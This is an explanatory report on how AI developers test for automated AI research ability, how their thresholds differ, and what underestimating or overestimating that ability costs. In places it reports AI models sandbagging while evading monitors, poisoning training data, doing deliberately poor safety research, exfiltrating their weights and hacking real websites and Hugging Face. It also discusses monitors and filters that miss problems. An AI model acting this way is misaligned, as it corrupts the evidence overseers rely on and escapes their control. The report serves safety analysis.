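# Underestimating and overestimating automated AI research: what each error costs and how tests should allow for it

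## What does it mean to underestimate or overestimate AI research ability?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI with little or no human help. The companies that build the most capable models test for this ability because models that improve their own successors could bring new capabilities, including dangerous ones, faster than safety research and public institutions can respond. The results help a company decide how tightly to guard a model and how closely to watch it. Underestimating the model's research ability may leave the company without protections it needs, while overestimating it may lead the company to pay for unnecessary ones.

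*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. The degree of automation can range from using a model only to suggest hypotheses to running teams of artificial researchers that carry a project from start to finish. As Chan and colleagues point out, most existing benchmarks cover software engineering. They offer much less evidence on whether a model can pick an idea worth testing.

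### Tests, affordances and elicitation

A test of research ability gives a model a piece of research work and scores the result. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for a model it released in September, describes five such tests. One consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix; Astra scored 78%. Another gives the model one H100 (an Nvidia data-centre chip) and a script that trains a small language model, and scores it on the share of training time it saves. The best human solution saves 72%. A third, PostTrainBench Lite, gives the model five hours, one H100, internet access, a store of datasets and a language model that has not been fine-tuned. The model must improve that language model's score on a benchmark in, say, mathematics or coding. It earns 0 for no improvement and 1 for matching an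 existing version of the language model that follows instructions.

All of these are small samples of research. OpenAI cautions that success on the training-speed test does not show that a model can design and operate training runs at the scale of the company's largest models.

The chip, the five hours, the internet connection and the datasets are affordances, meaning whatever a model receives during a test. Hints, feedback and repeated attempts count too. In OpenAI's test with machine-learning competitions, the model can submit up to three solutions and see how each one scores. Different affordances can change a result even if the model stays the same. The full PostTrainBench allows ten hours and the Lite version five, so a seven-hour training plan fits only the full version.

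Suppose an evaluator asks a model to make a training script run twice as fast. The model gets one attempt, half an hour on one chip and no advice, and it fails. The evaluator then allows twenty attempts and a day on eight chips, and tells the model that data loading is slowing the script down. The same model now passes. The extra attempts alone could account for much of the difference. If the model succeeds on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. However, extra attempts only help if someone can identify a successful one. Here the evaluator can simply time the script, but checking a research idea may take weeks of experiments.

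Irregular, a security laboratory, found a gap of this kind when it tested Astra for OpenAI on ten long hacking exercises. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The nine out of ten is the more useful figure for judging whether a patient attacker could ever succeed, while the 59% is more useful for deciding how far to rely on the model.

The length of a test can matter as much as the number of attempts. OpenAI's security experts also asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. They allowed it web access and up to 64 helper agents, but did not allow themselves to give it any ideas. Astra produced its first working attack after 29 hours, so an evaluator who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so an evaluator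 who stopped at hour 29 would have overstated Astra's result. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public release.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Methods include better prompts, more computing power, and better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published guidelines under which evaluators look through a model's failures and correct the ones that would be easy to fix. METR concedes that evaluators can still underestimate the model if they mistake a fixable fault for a real limit, or if a fixable weakness never shows up as a distinct failure. They can also overestimate it if they excuse a failure that reflects a real limit.

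Some errors come from the test itself. OpenAI retired an older test of research ability after a review found that it included problems no model could have solved under the test conditions, which lowers scores. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a variable name containing "single_true" showed some early versions of its models how many right answers to look for, a flaw that can make a model seem more capable than it is. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without detection.

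A generous setting gives a model ample affordances to show the most it could do, while a realistic setting gives it only the affordances it would have in the use being judged. Google generally accepts the argument for generous settings, which is that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than the evaluators did. But Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes an exception for AI research. Google does not expect any other group to work significantly harder at AI research than it does, so it may also judge the ability by how much its models are speeding up its own progress.

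On that reasoning, if a company's researchers routinely give their models hints like the one in the training-script example, the hint distorts the answer only when the question is whether the model could do the work alone. Evidence from a company's own progress comes late, though, because staff must use a model for some time before any speedup shows.

### Anthropic's threshold

Whether an estimate is too high or too low matters most near a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. A miss (a false negative) means judging a dangerous ability to be absent when it is present, and a false alarm (a false positive) means judging it to be present when it is absent. The cost ratio is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. As this ratio rises, the action probability falls. The action probability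 is the probability of danger above which acting costs less, on average, than not acting.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has the most detailed threshold for AI research. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets two conditions, either of which is enough to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress, for reasons likely related to the automation of AI research.

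Anthropic would count progress as such an acceleration if it observed or expected overall AI capabilities to advance at double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity, such that a continuation of the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

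A doubling against both yardsticks is a demanding condition, but AI only has to be a plausible cause of the change, which is much easier to show than a proven one. The yardsticks also get harder to apply over time. As models do more of the work, the last period without significant AI help becomes more distant, and the comparison relies more on a guess about how fast people would have progressed alone.

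### Why 9-fold becomes 81-fold

"Double the rate of progress" means as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much compute and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, which together increase what Anthropic calls effective scale 9-fold. These gains compound, so two normal years bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), and a company progressing at double the rate achieves that in one year. The speed for any yearly gain is the exponent when the gain is written as a power of 9, so an 81-fold gain, or 9², is a speed of 2.

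Anthropic adds that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input does not necessarily yield twice the rate of progress. If, using Anthropic's own numbers, researchers became twice as productive and this doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would grow 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold. The company would still buy chips at the old pace, which contributes another factor of 3, so the total yearly gain would be 27-fold instead of 9-fold. Since 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5, overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast, not twice as fast.

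Even this figure assumes that doubling researchers' productivity doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. But researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait for the same scarce chips to run their experiments, and the easiest improvements tend to be found first. If the pace rises by only half, the overall speedup falls to 1.25.

| One year of progress | Gain from compute | Gain from algorithms | Combined gain | Speed against baseline |
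|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Researchers twice as productive; algorithms progress 1.5 times as fast | 3× | 5.2× | 15.6× | 1.25 |
| Researchers twice as productive; algorithms progress twice as fast | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Doubled rate of progress, through algorithms alone | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

In the last row, algorithms have to improve at three times their old pace to make up for the unchanged growth in compute. The split between compute and algorithms is only an illustration, and if algorithms had a larger share, the same productivity gain would speed up overall progress more. Still, anyone who concludes that a company has crossed Anthropic's threshold because its researchers get twice as much done may be raising a false alarm.

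An evaluator who starts from a test score must first estimate how much the model helps researchers, then how much that help speeds up AI progress. Either estimate can be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how directly benchmark results translate into productivity, given the friction of fitting AI into real work.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with their situation in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustainably for several months. At Critical, OpenAI would halt further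 development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework, which dates from April 2025, remains the foundation of its approach. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's score on the 41 bugs was below the indicative mark for High. In November, OpenAI rated the later GPT-6.2 Astra as High and GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

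Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, follows the April 2026 version (3.1) of Google's framework, which also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

So the same finding can meet one company's threshold and miss another's. Progress at three times the old rate would meet Anthropic's condition if automation were a plausible cause, but it would fall short of the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's Critical level. Under Google's wording, somebody would have to decide what "substantially" means. The levels also differ in how early anyone could know they had been reached. OpenAI labels its fivefold speedup a lagging indicator, and Google's acceleration level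 is also reached only after the speedup happens, whereas Anthropic can count its threshold as crossed on the basis of a forecast.

### A wrong estimate and a wrong decision

An estimate of how much AI speeds up research can be wrong and still lead to the right decision. Suppose a company adds new safeguards when progress reaches twice the baseline rate. If it estimates 1.5 times and the truth is 1.8, it has underestimated the speedup but is still right not to act. If it estimates 1.9 and the truth is 2.1, the error is smaller, but the company fails to act when it should. If it estimates 4 and the truth is 2.5, it has overestimated badly but is still right to act. A forecaster who wants to know how soon much stronger models will arrive would care about all three errors.

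In November 2026, METR and Anthropic differed over an estimate in this way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. The review also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement about ability did not change the conclusion about risk.

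It also matters what the estimate is about. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart. In the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. In a securities filing the next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner observes that both can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. An evaluator could measure Mythos 5.2 perfectly and still be wrong about whether Anthropic had met its own threshold.

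## What is lost if a dangerous research ability is missed?

A company that misses a dangerous research ability keeps using safeguards it chose for weaker models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a list of measures that Anthropic, as of August 2026, planned to complete by the time its models reach the AI research threshold. The list includes ambitious security projects to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers, logs of all critical development work that AI systems would search for signs of trouble, systematic checks of how its models tend to behave, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Mowshowitz thinks the company was not close to finishing the list. If Anthropic underestimates its models, it will think it has more time to finish than it does.

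### The harms, and which of them a company can reverse

Safety and security work may fall behind. If a security upgrade takes a year to build and AI progress doubles in speed, the models it has to protect will have advanced by two years of normal progress when it is ready, instead of one, and the upgrade may be too weak for them. The notes of an earlier talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, add that a burst of progress might come just as extremely dangerous capabilities emerge and older alignment techniques, which keep a model's behaviour in line with its developers' intentions, stop working. A company can catch up by pausing development, provided nothing irreversible has already happened. It can also use its models for safety work, but that closes the gap only if they help with safety as much as they help with making models more capable.

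Theft is harder to repair because nobody can recall a copied file. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. If it can do AI research, a thief can also use it to build better models. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's protection of its weights was still at a level called ASL-3, while the protection intended for the threshold is much stronger. Anthropic lists among the harms an authoritarian regime building a self-reinforcing lead in AI and gaining sudden advances in warfare and surveillance. A stolen research model would help such a regime start building that lead.

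A miss can also make the evidence about later models unreliable, because AI systems now produce much of it. At Anthropic, Claude models review code changes, read logs of how staff use Claude, and rate whether training tasks reward seeking power. A second filter on the logs cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine problems. After this filtering, people read roughly 50 transcripts a week.

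Anthropic's list of ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe includes poisoning the training data of future models and doing deliberately poor safety research. An evaluator who thinks a model can't do either has little reason to check its work. Once the company discovers the mistake, it can redo the safety research with people or a model it trusts. But it may also have to retrain every model whose data the first one worked on, which costs more with each new generation.

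Governments and other outsiders learn later still. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public one. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a workshop report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, and outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI labs. Better disclosure rules would not fix a miss, because a company cannot report an ability it does not know about. A government can still pass a law late, but it will have lost months in which it might have prepared.

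Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. According to Mowshowitz, the irreversible ones amount to a model copying its own weights out of the company and a model running inside the company persistently and without permission. If a harm is reversible, the damage from missing a dangerous ability depends mostly on how long the miss lasts, but an irreversible harm can occur even if the ability is missed for only a week.

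Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's list is too narrow. Anthropic ties unbounded harm to models with dangerous goals and treats extreme acceleration as a further risk, but Mowshowitz thinks AI could do unbounded harm without either. Anthropic has reached no consensus on how likely these outcomes are, but considers them at least plausible once AI can automate nearly everything people do to advance research in key fields.

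### The cost of noticing late

Suppose AI doubles the rate of progress at a company, and the company takes four months to notice. Its models will have improved as much as they normally would in eight. If effective scale normally grows 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it will have grown about 4.3-fold instead of 2.1-fold. If the company then spends six months building the missing safeguards while development continues, its models will have made twenty months of normal progress in the ten months before those safeguards are ready.

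A dangerous ability could realistically go unrecognised for about four months. On 5 November, METR published its view that the models Anthropic had in mid-July, 113 days earlier, might already have crossed the early warning threshold. People at Anthropic may have suspected this sooner, but outsiders had no such assessment until then.

Other errors have lasted longer. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic had not noticed. If the rate of progress doubled, a miss of that length would let through as much progress as 22 months at the original rate. Mowshowitz also describes a test in which models had unintended internet access and hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only in a large retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

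Misses may also become harder to spot. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Once models score near the top of a test, their scores no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

Anthropic worries more about AI-driven research that compounds than about a steady doubling of the pace of progress. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company describes as "most decision-relevant" the case where compounding increases effective scale between 1,000-fold and 10-billion-fold within a year. At the ordinary rate of 9-fold a year, the lower figure would take a little over three years and the upper one about ten and a half. Doubling the pace of progress yields only 81-fold growth in a year. Anthropic therefore treats a doubling as a potential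 early warning, not as evidence that the threat has already arrived.

If gains of this size came evenly through the year, missing the ability for four months would allow between one and three and a half years' worth of ordinary progress in that time. Compounding would concentrate the gains towards the end of the year, so a four-month miss would allow less progress early in the year and far more late in it.

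### How a doubling could hide a tenfold speedup

A warning that comes only once overall progress has doubled may come too late to be useful. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that by then AI may already be speeding up researchers' work about tenfold. Cotra's argument starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress there had roughly doubled. Cotra was not involved in that assessment and relies on its public version.

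As in Anthropic's illustration, algorithms must improve at more than twice their old pace to produce a doubling on their own. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times the old pace, then widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour and the compute used for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that more of one can partly make up for less of the other. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula from economics, the pace of progress is then proportional to √(labour × compute). If compute is fixed, doubling the pace takes 2² = 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times.

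Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose total research effort had to double every year just to keep algorithms improving at their old pace. At twice that pace, researchers use up the easy ideas twice as fast, so effort has to quadruple every year. Hiring and new chips still supply one doubling, and AI has to supply the other. Because labour counts for only half of the effort, the labour speedup from AI must grow fourfold each year. A speedup that starts at 4 would have to reach about 10 after eight months to keep progress at twice its old rate. Cotra's own figure, after several months of acceleration, is also about 10, and she stresses that much more or much less is plausible.

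Cotra compares having ten times the labour to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, with reading, thinking and typing all sped up equally. Hiring ten times the staff would achieve less, because large teams lose time to coordination.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not be surprised by an overall speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and they put the part due to AI at 1.7. The table below shows the labour speedup for several values, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. It keeps Anthropic's even split between compute and algorithms, and varies how much labour matters relative to experiment compute.

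| Overall speedup due to AI | Required pace of algorithms | Labour speedup if labour counts for 70% | If 50% | If 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2× | 2.6× | 5× |
| 1.7× | 2.4× | 3.5× | 6× | 19× |
| 2× | 3× | 5× | 9× | 39× |
| 3× | 5× | 10× | 25× | 214× |

A tenfold speedup is well within this range, but so are twofold and fortyfold speedups. The formula may also be wrong. If labour and compute cannot replace each other at all, and researchers are already waiting for chips, no amount of faster thinking or extra labour would double the pace.

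Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate that internal models speed them up about twelvefold. This is weak evidence, because people may judge mainly by the tasks where AI helps them most. Thomas Kwa, in a post on code output and research speed, considers the case where everything other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that other work took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could at most double their output. For a true tenfold speedup, AI would have to help with at least nine-tenths of the job.

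### Whether the acceleration compounds

If AI speeds up research by a fixed amount, we lose a fixed number of months for each month we miss the ability. If each better model speeds up research further, the monthly loss grows. Cotra considers the second case a reasonable default, and notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

Small differences in how the process feeds back on itself greatly affect its speed. Suppose a company needs six months for its next doubling of effective scale. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) take 27 months. If each takes 25% more time instead, ten doublings take almost 17 years.

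Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the process into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first link, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour. They also somewhat support the third, since part of the recent speedup came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. But the more of the speedup that came from easier progress, the less labour AI must have supplied, and the lower Cotra's figure should be.

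Davidson changes his mind least about the second link. He thinks a doubling driven by labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but a shortage of compute could still slow progress later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, and researchers could not discover those without larger training runs. He concludes that an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, is more likely than he had thought but far from inevitable.

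The dispute over compute is older than METR's findings. Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that progress through software could be especially fast because it does not have to wait for new factories, and that it could outpace society's ability to adapt. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*, the research organisation Epoch AI replies that if compute and labour are complements, each needing more of the other, the acceleration stalls when compute runs out.

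*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic. That is some evidence for compounding, but a bottleneck that slows research only at four times the old pace would not show up when research is only twice as fast. More data may not settle the question soon. The experts at CSET's workshop started from different assumptions about how AI research works, and CSET concluded that new evidence might not resolve their disagreement.

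### The case against runaway progress

In September 2026 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, responded to an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's research work AI performs. Some readers had taken the chart as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching. Narayanan argues that they skipped several steps. A company can delegate tasks to AI without fully automating them, and can automate the tasks without automating the whole research process. Even automating the whole process need not speed up progress. Faster progress need not lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves itself, and recursive self-improvement need not end in an explosion.

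Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected output to rise dramatically once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams that have since reached that point ship software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and the benefit to users remains unclear. Narayanan expects AI research to go the same way as researchers hand nearly all of their work to AI.

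He also points to a paradox in science, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress, by most measures, has slowed. Output is easy to count, but progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so an organisation can end up maximising output instead. AI could make this worse if everyone relies on similar models and their ideas converge.

On this view, people would still have work even if AI did every task a company can specify, because much of research lies between those tasks, in decisions that are hard to formalise. Narayanan considers this human bottleneck essential for keeping control, and thinks a closed loop without people is a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, makes a similar distinction within AI research. He expects models to become superhuman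 at the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together, which would make experiments far easier without making the resulting models dramatically different in nature.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between what AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and what it does on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They also argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than capability does. If AI discovered drugs much faster, for instance, patients would still wait years for clinical trials.

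METR's finding counts against one step of Narayanan's argument, because heavy delegation at Anthropic does seem to have come with faster progress. The software precedent may also apply poorly to AI research. A software company has to wait for users to benefit, whereas an AI company can see within days whether a change makes training cheaper. But METR's published measure is an index of benchmarks, most of which have answers that are easy to check. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the gap, progress on such an index could double while progress in judgement and originality lags well behind.

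None of these critics dismisses self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve, to get early warning of it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that it could break with past experience, though he does not expect any milestone inside a laboratory to put everyone out of work suddenly.

### What a miss costs if the sceptics are right

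The same four-month miss causes very different losses under each view. The 1.25 in the table comes from the earlier example in which bottlenecks limit the effect of doubled productivity.

| What AI does to progress | Speed against baseline | Ordinary progress in a four-month miss | Extra progress let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation without faster progress | 1 | 4 months | none |
| Twice the productivity, with bottlenecks | 1.25 | 5 months | 1 month |
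| A doubled rate of progress | 2 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 1,000-fold gain in a year | 3.1 | 13 months | 9 months |
| 10-billion-fold gain in a year | 10.5 | 42 months | 38 months |

In the first two rows, security and safety work barely falls behind, and a stolen model gives the thief a smaller lead. People still make the decisions between tasks, so they may notice the model's growing ability sooner and end the miss earlier. The cost ratio is therefore lower, and there is less reason to act on weak evidence.

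The slow institutions that Kapoor and colleagues describe delay AI's effects on medicine or employment, which gives society more time after a dangerous ability is missed. But they would also slow a government's response, and late notice does more damage when a government needs two years to prepare than when it needs two months. Kapoor and colleagues want far more investment in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. That investment could limit the damage even when nobody has estimated a model's ability correctly.

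Some of the harm does not depend on faster AI progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* observes that securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems matters much more if they can build their own successors. Part of that concern already applies when a model only reviews code and checks training data. If its developer has underestimated what it can do in that role, the model could corrupt the evidence about its successor.

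## What does a false alarm restrict, and at what cost?

A company that wrongly concludes its model has crossed a capability threshold has to take whatever measures the threshold triggers. These can range from security work it had already planned to a halt in development.

### What each company has to do

Anthropic keeps two lists of measures for its AI research threshold. One covers what it expects to do regardless of what other companies do: the security projects, development logs, behaviour checks and safeguard testing that Mowshowitz quotes, and public risk reports reviewed by at least one independent expert. Anthropic treats many of these measures as public goals it will grade itself on rather than hard commitments.

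The other list is a recommendation to the whole industry and is far more demanding. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that nobody, not even a team backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic thinks this would require security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the models themselves have dangerous goals. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally. If it raises a false alarm, it may finish some security work sooner than necessary, but in most circumstances it can keep training and selling its models.

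At OpenAI, a High rating for AI self-improvement requires a set standard of security controls. A High rating in cybersecurity requires the same standard, plus safeguards against misuse and against misaligned models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company was already treating all three of its July models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Wrongly rating one of them High for AI self-improvement as well would have added almost nothing to what OpenAI had to do. A false alarm at the Critical level would restrict OpenAI far more, because it would halt development.

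Google recommends RAND's security level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI progress and level 4 for models that can automate a research team. For both kinds of model, it also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways. It can continue developing the model without one. Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends, for example if it matches the security other companies give similar models.

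| Threshold | What it triggers | Does development stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI research | Security projects, logs, behaviour checks, safeguard testing, outside review | Only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, High | Security controls | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Yes, until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google, acceleration | Level 3 security; safety case for release and high-risk internal use | No, if Google judges security adequate |
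| Google, automation | Level 4 security; the same safety case | No, if Google judges security adequate |

Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its formal levels. When a model reaches one, Google investigates how close the model is to the formal level, and can raise the alert threshold if the model isn't very close. A false alarm at that stage leads to little more than an investigation.

### How Anthropic's 2026 rewrite changed the price

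Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stricter policy, which committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards and to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not its competitors did the same. Anthropic says it changed the policy because of a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

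Suppose the full set of safeguards takes six months to build. Under the old commitment, a false alarm would have delayed Anthropic by six months for nothing. A true alarm would have caused the same delay, but Anthropic would have had the safeguards before it went any further. Under the new policy, it can usually keep working in both cases, so a false alarm causes less delay and a true one provides less protection. The test result therefore matters less, even though the model is just as dangerous. If Anthropic would have continued with partial safeguards anyway, failing to detect the ability means it goes without only those partial safeguards.

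The old logic still applies in one situation. If Anthropic has a model past the threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it commits to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It would also stop waiting once it no longer believed it had a significant lead. A false alarm could therefore use up Anthropic's lead, but should not leave it far behind.

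Anthropic also commits to delay if all its competitors at or near the threshold can show that they have contained the risk and it can't yet do the same. A false alarm would then make it fall behind, but only behind careful companies. Anthropic expects that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, so how much harm a false alarm does depends partly on the judgement of whoever is in charge at the time.

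### Two precautions under uncertainty

Companies sometimes take expensive precautions before they know whether a model is dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic did so in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026, though neither case concerned AI research.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, although it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold for them. It could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and tighter security for the model's weights. Users lost help with only a narrow range of subjects. Earlier that month, Anthropic had also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated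 insiders, which presumably made the precaution cheaper.

These restrictions are still in place, and in July 2026 Anthropic promised to maintain or strengthen them. By then it had concluded that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, did have the ability in question. This doesn't show whether Opus 4 had it. If Opus 4 did not, Anthropic adopted the safeguards at most about a year early.

OpenAI faced a similar doubt about Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in the model. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything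 Astra did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the consequences in more detail. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and was still delaying its largest planned run. A significant number of Astra jobs remained on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure.

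The doubt about Astra caused only part of this cost. In July other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to that incident. The document also reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, and that OpenAI had concluded after more tests that Astra did reach the Critical level. By then Astra had taken full control of a hardened operating system as well as attacking the browser. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

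So the Astra precaution was not a false alarm, and the Opus 4 precaution may not have been one either. The two cases show the downsides of acting early, but not how often early action turns out to be unnecessary. Neither company stopped all work on its model. OpenAI let work that met its new security requirements continue, even at a level where its framework refers to halting development.

A false alarm about AI research could last longer than one about cyberattacks. An attack on a browser either works or fails, so OpenAI resolved its doubt in less than a month. Establishing whether a model is speeding up research can take many months, and a cautious company would have to keep its precautions in place until then. The precautions would also affect different people. Blocking questions about pathogens affects few users because few ever ask them, but a company's own researchers use its models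 for AI research every day, and restricting that use would slow the company's main work.

### Delays, monitoring and refused work

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. Without more chips, it can run only about 83% (100/120) as much of that work as before. When the monitors flag what looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI also expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is mistaken. This keeps the time lost to each mistaken flag short, but a research group whose experiments set off many of them could still lose a lot of working time.

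These restrictions also affect customers. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with plans to give more defenders access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company admitted this would prevent some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI also warned that its monitors might interrupt long tasks that seem to have nothing to do with hacking. In ChatGPT the user can review the action and continue, but a task running through the company's programming interface stops.

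Even a correct judgement about a model leads to some mistaken refusals, because classifiers are imperfect. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its head of product management told Fortune (2026) that some harmless requests would initially be blocked. In a later post on the model's biology safeguards, Anthropic explained that starting with a very broad classifier let it give users access while it worked on a more precise one, instead of delaying the release. But if the judgement is a false alarm, none of the refusals prevents any harm, even when the classifier works as intended.

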